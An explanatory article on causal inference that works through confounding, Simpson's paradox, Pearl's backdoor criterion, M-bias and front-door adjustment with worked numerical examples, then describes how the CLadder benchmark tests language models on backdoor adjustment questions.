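# Whether Language Models Can Apply the Backdoor Criterion to Remove Confounding

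## Confounding and how adjustment removes it

Confounding occurs when a third variable makes two others move together, so that the association between them misrepresents the effect of one on the other. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the standard example: ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. The same problem arises, usually less obviously, when people try to learn the effect of a drug or a tax from records of what people happened to do. In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the backdoor criterion, a rule for deciding which variables an analyst must adjust for to remove confounding. People now ask language models causal questions, and researchers have begun to test whether the models can apply Pearl's rule.

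The treatment, written X, is the variable whose effect is in question, and it need not be medical (a price rise can be a treatment). The outcome, Y, is the variable it may affect. "Effect" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) explains it with hospitals that did and did not adopt a prenatal programme. Lower newborn mortality in the hospitals that adopted the programme does not show that it works, because an effect is a comparison of the same hospitals, at the same time, with and without the programme. For a whole population, the usual measure is the average treatment effect (ATE), which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone got the treatment and the average outcome if no one did. Nobody observes both averages. Real studies compare people who got the treatment with people who didn't, and the two groups may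 differ in ways that matter for the outcome.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Take 1,000 patients with some illness, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors give the treatment mostly to the severe ones.

| | Treated | Of whom recover | Untreated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
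| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Among severe cases, 50% of treated patients recover, against 40% of untreated patients. Among mild cases, the rates are 90% and 80%. The treated patients' recovery rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher in each group, yet it is 14 points lower overall, at 58% against 72%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because four in five treated patients were severe cases, while four in five untreated patients were mild ones. The overall comparison makes the treatment look harmful because it mostly compares severely ill patients with mildly ill ones.

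Severity is a confounder here, meaning a variable that creates a non-causal association between treatment and outcome. Severity does this in the simplest way, as a common cause of both. It affects whether a doctor prescribes the treatment and whether the patient recovers.

To adjust for severity, an analyst compares treated and untreated patients within each level of it and then averages over the levels, giving each level the weight it has in the whole population. Half of these patients are severe cases and half are mild, so the sums are:

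With treatment: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

Without treatment: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

After adjustment the treatment helps, by 10 points.

The raw figures, like the adjusted ones, are averages over severe and mild cases, and only the weights differ. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write them this way in *Causal Inference*. The 58% for treated patients is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, and the 72% for untreated patients is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%. If the treated patients had gone without treatment and recovered at the same rates as equally ill untreated patients, 48% of them would have recovered (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%). Treatment therefore raised their recovery rate by 10 points, from 48% to 58%. The 24-point gap between 48% and 72% comes from the treated group having more severe cases, and subtracting it from the 10-point effect gives the misleading raw difference of −14 points.

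In this example the effect is 10 points in both groups, so the weights would not matter as long as they were the same for treated and untreated patients. Usually they do matter. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, the recovery rate is 87% without a drug and 93% with it among men, and 69% without it and 73% with it among women. With 357 men and 343 women, the adjusted effect is about 5 points. It would be slightly larger in a population with a higher proportion of men.

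Wang and colleagues find this arithmetic in the epidemiology of 1844, under the name "direct standardization". The newer contribution is an explanation of when it gives a causal effect, which required a notation to distinguish two kinds of question.

### Seeing X and setting X

P(Y|X=1) is the probability of the outcome among cases where X happens to be 1. In the example, 58% of the treated patients recover. P(Y|do(X=1)) is the probability of the outcome if someone intervened to set X to 1 for everybody, including patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, and for recovery it is 70%.

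A causal graph makes it possible to work out what the change does. It is a diagram in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. In the graph for the 1,000 patients, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. To represent setting X, one erases every arrow into X and keeps the rest. If a health authority orders the treatment for everyone, severity no longer affects who gets it, though it still affects who recovers. In the ice cream case, arrows run from temperature to sales and from temperature to crime. Erasing the arrow into sales leaves no connection between sales and crime, so closing the shops would not change crime.

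Seeing and setting are the lower two of three rungs on what Pearl calls the ladder of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, names the rungs association, intervention and counterfactual. How often treated patients recover is a question of association. How many patients would recover if everyone got the treatment is a question about an intervention. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a patient who was treated and did not recover would have recovered without the treatment. Experiments can't in general answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can go back and repeat the same case without the treatment.

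*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that complete information about one rung almost never settles all the questions on the rungs above it. The first rung never settles all the questions on the second, because for any set of mechanisms there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but different effects. The paper also constructs an imaginary case that is the reverse of the 1,000 patients. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Survival is 74% among those who take the drug and 32% among those who don't, but 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no one did.

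### Deriving the adjustment formula

In general form, with Z for the confounder, adjustment looks like this:

P(Y|do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y|X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

Σ_z means the sum over all values z of Z. The left side describes an intervention, while the right side contains only quantities that an analyst can calculate from ordinary records. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the right side from the left in three steps. They write P_m for probabilities in the modified world, after the arrows into X are removed from the graph, so P(Y|do(X=x)) equals P_m(Y|X=x) by definition.

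The first step splits the patients of the modified world by severity:

P_m(Y|X=x) = Σ_z P_m(Y|X=x, Z=z) P_m(Z=z|X=x)

What licenses this is the law of total probability. It holds for any probabilities whatever, so no causal assumption has come in yet.

The second step replaces P_m(Z=z|X=x) with P_m(Z=z). This is valid because the modified graph has no arrow from severity to treatment, so the two are independent, and the share of severe cases among treated people equals their share in the population, one half. In the actual records, four fifths of treated people are severe cases. Using P(Z=z|X=x) from those records instead gives the raw 58% again.

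The third step replaces P_m with the ordinary P in the two remaining terms. P_m(Z=z) becomes P(Z=z), because ordering the treatment for everyone does not change how ill people were beforehand. P_m(Y|X=x, Z=z) becomes P(Y|X=x, Z=z), on the grounds that a severe case responds to the treatment the same way whether a doctor chose it or an authority imposed it. This step relies on an assumption about the world that Wang and colleagues call modularity. Under modularity, intervening on one variable does not change the mechanisms behind the others. The step also requires that there be no hidden common cause, meaning no unmeasured difference between the severe cases who got the treatment and those who didn't.

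Modularity is often reasonable, but it can fail. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a patient who has to take a drug despite religious objections and may not respond as a willing patient would. Wang and colleagues add that giving a treatment can change how patients behave or report the outcome.

Under those assumptions, if all 1,000 patients got the treatment, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, for a total of 700. A randomized trial doesn't need the formula, because a coin flip decides who gets the treatment. No arrow points into X, so the modified world is the same as the real one and the raw comparison gives the effect.

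An equivalent version of the formula uses division instead of averaging. It divides the number of treated patients who recovered in each group by the chance that a patient in that group got the treatment, then adds the results. For the severe cases that is 200 / 0.8 = 250, and for the mild ones 90 / 0.2 = 450, so the total is 700 again. This version makes it easy to see that adjustment can fail when a group's chance of treatment is zero, since the formula would then divide by zero.

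### When there is no one to compare

The formula needs both treated and untreated cases at every level of Z that occurs in the population. Epidemiologists call this condition positivity and write it 0 < P(X=1|Z=z) < 1.

Suppose the doctors had given the treatment to all 500 severe cases, of whom 250 recovered, and had dealt with the mild cases as before. No severe case would then be untreated, so P(Y|X=0, Z=severe) would be zero divided by zero. The recovery rate with everyone treated would still be 70%, but the rate with no one treated would be half of 80% plus half of an unknown number. If none of the severe cases would have recovered untreated, that rate is 40%, and the treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 points. If all of them would have, it is 90%, and the treatment lowers the recovery rate by 20 points. The records are consistent with both of these effects and with any effect between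 them.

Statistical software will often produce an estimate anyway. Labrecque describes a version of the hospital example in which only tertiary hospitals (large specialist centres) took up the programme, and it made no difference there. A regression that adjusts for hospital type returns an effect of zero, and an analyst could easily conclude that the programme works nowhere, although the estimate comes entirely from the tertiary hospitals. In the patient example, a similar regression would return 10 points, the figure for the mild cases. That estimate would be correct for all patients only if severe cases benefited by the same amount.

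Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic and stochastic forms of the positivity condition. The deterministic form fails when some people cannot get the treatment at all. For example, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, explains that under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so collecting more hospital records will not add treated patients of that kind. The stochastic form fails when a combination of treatment and patient characteristics is possible but, by chance, nobody in the data has it. A bigger sample may help in that case. An analyst can also drop the groups that lack a comparison, but according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the estimate then applies only to the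 people who remain and so answers a different question from the original one.

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* lists three assumptions behind causal estimates: the treatment means the same thing for everyone who gets it, no unmeasured confounding remains, and positivity holds. According to the paper, only positivity can be checked directly. Anyone with the data can do this by looking for empty cells.

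Errors in recorded data are harder to spot than empty cells. Labrecque points out that adjusting for a badly measured confounder removes less of the confounding. Suppose that in the 1,000-patient example, clerks enter the wrong severity for one patient in ten, at random. Patients recorded as severe then recover at a rate of 51% with treatment and 52% without, and those recorded as mild at 78% and 79%. The adjusted effect is about −1 point, even though the treatment's actual benefit is 10 points.

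### Where the graph comes from

We have assumed so far that severity came before treatment and affected it, but the table of patients doesn't establish that. The counts could be the same if Z were blood pressure at the end of the study, with "severe" now meaning high, and the treatment affected Z instead of the other way round. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a case with this structure. No arrow would then point into X, so seeing X and setting X would give the same result, and the raw comparison would be correct. The treatment would do harm, by 14 points, because it would leave 80% of patients with high blood pressure when only 20% would have it otherwise. Adjusting for Z would still give +10, but that would now be wrong, so reversing the arrow between X and Z reverses the advice to a doctor even though the data are identical.

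Collecting more of the same data would not show whether the three-arrow graph for treatment, outcome and confounder is correct. Pearl observes that this graph has no testable implications, because it can fit any set of counts. By leaving out other arrows, it assumes that recovery does not affect severity or treatment, that treatment does not affect severity, and that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery. Other graphs have consequences that an analyst can check. If A affects B, B affects C and there are no other arrows, then A and C should be unrelated among cases with the same value of B. But Wang and colleagues note that a graph in which B affects both A and C has the same consequence, even though changing A would change C only in the first graph.

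*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) argues that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. One result is that confounders have no purely statistical definition. An older definition, a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, fits both severity and end-of-study blood pressure, but the analyst should adjust only for severity. If an assumption is wrong, data on a million patients would only give the analyst the same wrong answer more precisely. The analyst therefore has to base the graph on other knowledge, typically of how doctors prescribe and what the treatment does to the body, before working out which variables to adjust for.

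## The backdoor criterion and the variables it rules out

An analyst who has a causal graph still has to decide which of its variables to adjust for. Adjusting for all of them is not safe, because some variables create bias when an analyst adjusts for them. The backdoor criterion is a test of whether a proposed adjustment set is valid, meaning that adjusting for it yields the causal effect. Pearl's 1993 paper was a short comment in the journal *Statistical Science*. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives the definition in full. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion for a treatment X and an outcome Y if:

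1. Z contains no effect of X, whether direct or indirect, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

A path is any chain of arrows that joins X to Y without visiting a variable twice, and the arrows may point either way. Paths with an arrow into X are backdoor paths, so called because one can picture them entering X from behind. (The name has nothing to do with backdoors in computer security, which are hidden ways into a system.)

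Pearl proves that if a set of variables meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the causal effect, with Z now standing for the whole set. This holds whatever form the relationships take, linear or not. Applying the criterion requires only a causal diagram, so a researcher can work out what to measure before collecting any data.

### When a set of variables blocks a path

A variable in the middle of a path can sit there in three ways, depending on the arrows on either side of it.

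| Junction | Shape | If one does not adjust for B | If one adjusts for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | Open | Blocked |
| Fork | A ← B → C | Open | Blocked |
| Collider | A → B ← C | Blocked | Open |

Holding the middle variable of a fork or chain fixed removes the association that passes through it, as most people would expect. In the ice cream example, temperature is the middle of a fork, and the association between sales and crime disappears among days of equal temperature. A drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure is an example of a chain. If the drug works only that way, then among people with the same blood pressure, knowing who took it does not help predict who has a stroke.

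Adjusting for a collider, by contrast, can create an association between its causes. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, illustrate this with a lawn sprinkler on an automatic timer. Knowing the weather doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler has run. But if the grass is wet and the day is sunny, the sprinkler has probably run, because something must have wetted the grass. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent in general but associated among days with wet grass. Adjusting for an effect of the collider, such as wet footprints in the hall, can create the same association, though usually a weaker one.

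One blocked junction blocks the whole path. So Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the collider nor any of its effects is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it "d-separates" them (the d stands for "directional"), and they are independent among cases with the same values of Z, however strong the individual effects are.

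Collider bias can be calculated exactly in an example with two fair coins. Let X be the result of the first coin and Y the result of the second, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let Z be 1 if at least one coin lands heads. X has no effect on Y, and Y is 1 half the time whatever X is. Among the tosses with Z = 1, three results are equally likely: both heads, only the first heads, and only the second heads. When X = 1, Y is still 1 half the time, but when X = 0, Y is always 1, since one of the coins must have landed heads. Judging by these tosses alone, heads on the first coin seems to make heads on the second less likely by 50 percentage points.

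The full adjustment formula doesn't work for these tosses because X is never 1 when Z = 0, which violates positivity. But suppose the analyst has only a written record of Z, which is wrong one time in ten at random. The record is an effect of the collider Z, and every combination of X and the record occurs, so positivity holds.

| Record of Z | Share of tosses | Y = 1 when X = 1 | Y = 1 when X = 0 |
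|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 10% |

Averaging over the two rows gives 50% for X = 1 and 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% for X = 0. After adjustment, one coin appears to lower the other's chance of heads by 16 points, while the raw comparison gives the correct answer of zero.

### Checking a set step by step

To check a proposed set Z against the criterion:

1. Follow the arrows forward from X. If they lead to any variable in Z, the set fails.
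2. Delete every arrow that leaves X.
3. In the graph that remains, test whether Z d-separates X from Y. If it does, Z satisfies the criterion.

We delete the arrows out of X to remove the paths by which X affects Y, so that we can check whether anything else connects the two. To represent an intervention, we would instead delete the arrows *into* X.

It also removes some non-causal paths that start with an arrow out of X, such as X → C ← U → Y. These need no further check, because every such path contains a collider, and the first collider on it is an effect of X. Since Z contains no effects of X, that collider blocks the path.

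Listing every path by hand is impractical in a large graph, but a program doesn't have to. It usually searches outward from X along the arrows, using a rule at each variable to decide whether to continue. van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2018), in *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs*, show that the search time grows only in proportion to the number of variables plus arrows. Textor (2012), in *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams*, describes algorithms fast enough for people to explore graphs of tens to hundreds of variables interactively. Ordinary software can therefore apply the backdoor criterion once someone has supplied the graph.

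Checking every possible set of variables could still be slow, since 20 variables have about a million subsets. An analyst who has measured all the parents of X, meaning the variables with an arrow directly into X, can skip that search. The parents are a valid set unless Y is one of them, in which case X cannot affect Y anyway. Every backdoor path from X goes first through a parent of X. That parent can't be a collider on the path because one of its arrows points out, towards X, so adjusting for it blocks the path. A parent of X also can't be an effect of X, since the graph has no loops. For example, someone who knows and has recorded everything that doctors consider when they prescribe a drug can adjust for that and ignore the rest of the graph. The general criterion is for the more common situation in which some of those things are missing from the records.

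### The rule on small graphs

In the graph for the 1,000 patients, the only backdoor path is X ← severity → Y, so {severity} satisfies the backdoor criterion and the empty set does not.

The graph X → M → Y has a mediator, M, through which the treatment affects the outcome. No arrow points into X, so there are no backdoor paths and the raw comparison is correct. {M} fails the backdoor criterion because M is an effect of X. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, an analyst who adjusted for blood pressure at follow-up would conclude that the drug does nothing. Warnings against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects are old, and Pearl cites one from a 1958 textbook on experiments.

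Some researchers adjust for a mediator M on purpose, hoping to estimate the treatment's effect through other paths rather than its total effect. This estimate can also be wrong if an unmeasured variable U affects both M and Y, because M is then a collider on the path X → M ← U → Y, and adjusting for it opens that path.

The ban on effects of X also covers indirect effects, including effects of the outcome. For example, a researcher studying whether a drug prevents strokes should not adjust for whether patients later entered a rehabilitation clinic.

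People often get the graph X ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y wrong. Epidemiologists call it the M-graph because of its shape when drawn with U1 and U2 at the top. Z is a collider on the only backdoor path, so the empty set is valid, while adjusting for {Z} opens the path and creates M-bias. Z looks like a confounder because it correlates with both X and Y and may come before the treatment. The two coins are an instance of this graph in which X copies U1 and Y copies U2. If the analyst had measured U1, {Z, U1} would be valid, because adjusting for U1 closes the path again.

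Many graphs have several valid sets. van der Zander and colleagues use an example about whether low education raises the risk of diabetes. In their graph, family income in childhood affects education and also affects whether the mother has diabetes. The mother's genetic risk affects her own diabetes and her child's, and the mother's diabetes affects the child's as well. There are two backdoor paths:

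- education ← income → mother's diabetes → diabetes
- education ← income → mother's diabetes ← genetic risk → diabetes

With three variables available there are eight possible sets, and five of them are valid.

| Adjustment set | Valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or genetic risk alone | No | The path on which the mother's diabetes affects the child's is open |
| Mother's diabetes | No | It blocks that path but opens the one on which it is a collider |
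| Income, with or without either or both of the others | Yes | Both paths fork at income |
| Mother's diabetes and genetic risk | Yes | Each blocks one of the two paths |

Mother's diabetes can therefore be part of a valid set or make a set invalid, depending on which other variables are in it. If nobody had measured income or genetic risk, the graph alone would not show whether adjusting for the mother's diabetes increased or reduced the bias.

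All five sets give the same answer with unlimited data, so the choice among them depends on how cheaply and reliably the variables can be measured and how precise the estimate will be. A questionnaire can measure family income cheaply, but people with high incomes may be reluctant to report them. Measuring genetic risk is expensive but fairly reliable. Adding the mother's diabetes to the set may make the estimate more precise, because it predicts the child's diabetes well.

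An analyst might also consider which arrows are most likely to be missing from the graph. Ding and Miratrix find it plausible that family income directly affects the risk of diabetes. With that arrow added, {mother's diabetes, genetic risk} is no longer valid, but {income} still is. They also suggest that the mother's diabetes could affect the child's education. With that arrow added instead, {income} is no longer valid, but {mother's diabetes, genetic risk} still is.

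### Rubin and Pearl on adjusting for everything measured before treatment

The M-graph was central to a dispute between Pearl and Donald Rubin, a statistician who did much to shape the modern analysis of causal effects. Rubin (2008) argues that a researcher should design an observational study to approximate a randomized experiment, without looking at the outcomes, and should often reject a dataset for lacking key variables. In a randomized trial, treated and untreated people are alike on average in everything that preceded the treatment. A natural way to imitate this is to make the two groups alike in every pre-treatment variable the researcher has measured. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum had written that there was no reason to avoid adjusting for a variable that describes people before treatment.

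In a 2008 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, Ian Shrier asked Rubin whether this kind of adjustment could ever increase bias, and pointed to the M-graph. He was asking about propensity scores, which estimate each person's chance of getting the treatment given the measured variables. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that such adjustment could increase bias. In the M-graph, the raw comparison is unbiased, and adjustment adds bias. Propensity scores don't avoid the problem, because with enough data they give the same result as adjusting directly for the variables used to estimate them.

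Rubin disagreed. In a reply quoted in Pearl (2009), *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, he called leaving out observed variables "nonscientific ad hockery". He argued mainly that Bayesian analysts should condition on everything observed, and that M-bias is rare because it requires an improbable balance, like standing a cone on its tip.

Pearl replied to the Bayesian argument that the prior knowledge Bayesians are supposed to use includes knowledge of what causes what. Researchers already rely on such knowledge when they ignore measurements of mediators. Pearl conceded that a pure M-graph with no other bias may be uncommon, but held that graphs often contain an M-shaped part. His example came from Rubin's own work on tobacco lawsuits, where the first variable on a list for adjustment was seat-belt use. Seat-belt use reflects a person's attitudes to social norms, which may affect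 smoking, and attitudes to health and safety, which may affect lung disease. It does not itself affect smoking or lung disease, and adjusting for it could create a non-causal association between them.

Ding and Miratrix worked out how large the bias would be. They assumed linear relationships, put every variable on the same scale (mean 0, variance 1), and set the true effect of X on Y to zero. Let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the arrows U1 → X, U1 → Z, U2 → Z and U2 → Y. An analyst who adjusts for Z then gets an estimate of

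−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

instead of zero. Because this multiplies four numbers smaller than 1, it is usually tiny. If all four are 0.2, the bias is about −0.002, and if they are all 0.3, it is about −0.008. It does grow quickly, and at 0.6 the formula gives about −0.15.

Small changes to the graph can also reverse the advice. Suppose Z is a confounder as well as a collider, with arrows into X and Y, and all six arrows have strength 0.2. Adjusting for Z then changes the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017. Neither adjusting for Z nor leaving it out is exactly right if U1 and U2 are unmeasured, because this graph then has no valid adjustment set. If Z instead has no arrows into X or Y but U1 and U2 are correlated at 0.2, with the other strengths also at 0.2, adjusting for Z cuts the bias by a little under 30%. Ding and Miratrix think the seat-belt example departs from the pure M-graph in this way, since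 income and family background probably shape both kinds of attitude. They conclude that adjusting for everything measured before treatment is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

Pearl was right on the question Shrier asked, and the coins prove it. Rubin's advice holds up better as a rule of thumb for data with many weak, somewhat correlated influences, though Ding and Miratrix's results don't establish how often it fails in practice. They report, for example, that when Z is both a confounder and a collider and all the arrows are equally strong, adjusting gives the smaller bias in about 75% of the possible range of strengths, but nobody knows how real studies are distributed over that range. None of this matters when a question comes with an exact graph, and if that graph is a pure M, adjusting for Z alone is wrong.

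### Hidden common causes

Adjustment can sometimes remove confounding even when a common cause of the treatment X and the outcome Y is unmeasured. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes an illness more severe and also slows recovery in other ways, and doctors prescribe on the basis of severity alone. The backdoor paths are X ← severity → Y and X ← severity ← gene → Y. Adjusting for severity blocks both, so the analyst does not need to know about the gene. Adjusting for a measured variable between the unmeasured cause and the outcome can also work. In X ← U → W → Y, where U is unmeasured, adjusting for W is enough.

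If the hidden cause instead acts on both directly, as in X ← U → Y, no combination of measured variables can block the path, because U is the only variable between X and Y. Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets*, use such a path to illustrate a graph with no valid backdoor set. According to Pearl, if X also affects Y directly, any part of the association could be due to the hidden cause, and without further assumptions no method can compute the effect from the observed data, however many cases there are.

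A randomized experiment solves the problem where one is possible. Baishya and Srinivasan (2025) write in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling* that randomization severs all backdoor paths into the treatment, including those through causes nobody has thought of.

Without an experiment, a measured mediator can sometimes help, even though it is useless as an ordinary adjustment variable. Pearl's example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and cancer (Y), with a hidden gene that affects both smoking and cancer. Assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the gene does not affect tar. The effect of smoking on tar then needs no adjustment, because the only backdoor path between them, smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar, has a collider at cancer. The effect of tar on cancer has the backdoor path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, which adjusting for smoking blocks. Combining the two effects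 gives the front-door formula:

P(Y|do(X=x)) = Σ_m P(M=m|X=x) Σ_x′ P(Y|X=x′, M=m) P(X=x′)

The inner sum is ordinary adjustment for smoking, and the outer sum averages over how much tar a given level of smoking produces.

Another option is an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment, has no other route to the outcome and shares no causes with the outcome. In a trial where some patients don't take the drug they were assigned, the random assignment is such a variable. If the relationships are linear, dividing the instrument's association with the outcome by its association with the treatment gives the effect. Without an assumption of that sort, an instrument generally gives only upper and lower limits on the effect. If none of these methods is available, a researcher can do a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the whole result.

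### Valid sets that fail the criterion

Every set that satisfies the backdoor criterion is valid, but some valid sets don't satisfy it. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives an example with a drug X, an outcome Y soon afterwards, and long-term alcohol abuse Z. Researchers studying the drug don't know whether the drinking came before or after it. If the drinking came before, it damaged the liver and so affected both the reaction to the drug and the outcome. Z is then a confounder, and {Z} satisfies the criterion. If the drinking came after, it had no time to affect the outcome, and the graph is Z ← X → Y. {Z} then fails the criterion because Z is an effect of X, but it is still a valid adjustment set.

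Adjusting for Z is nevertheless harmless in the second graph. Z and Y are independent among people with the same X, so P(Y|X=x, Z=z) equals P(Y|X=x) for every z. The adjustment formula then averages identical numbers and gives P(Y|X=x), which is correct because this graph has no backdoor paths. So the researchers can adjust for drinking without finding out which graph is true.

Shpitser and colleagues replace the ban on all effects of X with a narrower one. For a single treatment, their adjustment criterion is that:

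1. Z contains no variable that lies on a causal path from X to Y, and no effect of such a variable (X itself does not count as lying on the path), and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that is not causal.

The blocking condition has to cover more than backdoor paths, because adjusting for an effect of X that is not on a causal path to Y can still bias the estimate. In X → Z ← U → Y, adjusting for Z opens a path that is not a backdoor path, since it starts with an arrow out of X. The criterion with this wider blocking condition is complete, meaning that if a set fails it, adjusting for that set gives the wrong effect for some probability distribution consistent with the graph. Grading by the backdoor criterion alone will mark some correct answers wrong.

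The difference matters less to someone who needs only one valid set. Shpitser and colleagues prove that removing the variables X affects from any valid set leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. So with a single treatment, some set satisfies the criterion whenever adjustment is possible. With several treatments, van der Zander and colleagues point out, this can fail. Suppose X1 affects X2, both affect Y, and the question is what happens to Y if someone sets both X1 and X2. The path X2 ← X1 → Y has an arrow into a treatment, and no adjustment set can block it because X1 is itself a treatment. No set therefore satisfies the criterion, even though the comparison is correct without adjustment.

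If any valid set exists among the measured variables, another valid set consists of all measured direct and indirect causes of X or Y, except X, Y and anything on a causal path between them. An analyst who is unsure of the graph can use this rule, because it doesn't require knowing how those causes affect one another. The rule also excludes Z in the M-graph, because Z affects neither X nor Y there.

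A causal graph may be incomplete. Data alone often determine only some of the arrows' directions, and the graph may omit unmeasured variables. Maathuis and Colombo (2015), in *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion*, extend Pearl's rule to both situations. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, give a single complete criterion that covers these graphs as well as ordinary ones, and the free software package dagitty can list every adjustment set that satisfies it.

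## CLadder: choosing between two methods of comparison

Software that applies the backdoor criterion needs a graph as its input, but people usually ask causal questions in words. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a language model can answer such questions. Each item describes a small causal graph in everyday sentences and asks a yes-or-no question about it. One of the ten question types is about the backdoor criterion. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) count more than 380 citations of the CLadder paper and more than 20 other studies that have used its questions. They argue that high scores on CLadder do not show causal reasoning. Their argument is good for some question types but much weaker for the backdoor items.

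### How CLadder writes a question

The CLadder program generates each question by picking a question type, a causal graph and a set of probabilities at random. It computes the right answer from them, then fits everything except the answer into a short-story template. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, and researchers can generate new questions if they worry that models have memorised the published ones.

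The stories begin by limiting what the reader may assume. In two examples that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) reprint in *CounterBench*, the reader has to imagine a self-contained world without unmentioned factors or causal relationships. This rules out hidden common causes. Each arrow then becomes a sentence of the form "A has a direct effect on B", followed by any further facts or numbers and then the question. In one example, a man in a room and a candle both affect the room. In the other, "having a brother" replaces the man, so that common knowledge about people and candles can't give a model the answer. Other versions use invented words for the variables.

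The ten question types cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. *Caliper* (2026), a later study of the same questions, puts backdoor adjustment questions on the second rung, along with those about the average treatment effect and collider bias.

A backdoor item names a treatment, an outcome and a third variable, and describes two methods. One compares treatment and outcome "case by case" according to the third variable, and the other compares them overall. The model has to decide whether one method is better than the other. The only options are to adjust for the third variable or for nothing, so the model doesn't have to search for an adjustment set. It doesn't have to calculate anything either.

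The case-by-case method is right for an item of this kind in which age directly affects both vaccination and hospital admission, and vaccination directly affects hospital admission. The graph is the same as for the 1,000 patients, with age in place of severity, so adjusting for age is valid and the overall comparison is not. If older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to go to hospital, the overall comparison can make even a good vaccine look harmful.

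The next example changes only the third variable. Vaccination again directly affects hospital admission, and both directly affect whether a nurse phones the patient afterwards. The phone call is an effect of vaccination, so adjusting for it breaks the first condition of the criterion. No arrow points into vaccination, so the overall comparison is right. Suppose nurses phone 90% of people who were in hospital, 50% of vaccinated people who were not, and 10% of unvaccinated people who were not.

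| | Vaccinated | Of whom admitted | Unvaccinated | Of whom admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoned | 540 | 90 (16.7%) | 260 | 180 (69.2%) |
| Not phoned | 460 | 10 (2.2%) | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The vaccine prevents ten admissions per hundred people. Nurses phoned 40% of the whole group, so the case-by-case method gives admission rates of 8.0% for vaccinated people (0.4 × 16.7% + 0.6 × 2.2%) and 29.3% for unvaccinated people. The difference, 21.3 percentage points, is more than double the vaccine's actual benefit.

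A model that always adjusts gets the first item right and the second wrong, and a model that never adjusts does the reverse. To get both right, a model has to use the direction of the arrows. One weakness of the format is that a question has a clear answer only if exactly one of the two methods works. Both methods are valid if the third variable affects the outcome but is unrelated to the treatment, and neither is valid if a hidden common cause acts directly on treatment and outcome.

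### Early scores and the CausalCoT prompt

Jin and colleagues thought the models of 2023 might still be far from reasoning reliably about causality. Clarke and colleagues later tested two models of that generation on 9,866 newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 71.0%. Guessing would get about 50%.

Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, short for causal chain of thought, which makes a model work through a question in six steps. As a sample response in Chen and colleagues shows, the model:

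1. writes out the causal graph as a list of arrows,
2. names the type of question,
3. puts the question into formal notation,
4. collects the data that the story provides,
5. derives what to calculate, and
6. does the calculation.

The first and fifth steps are the hard parts of a backdoor item, because the model has to get the arrows of the causal graph right and then draw the right conclusion from them. The prompt sets the order of the steps but leaves the causal inference to the model.

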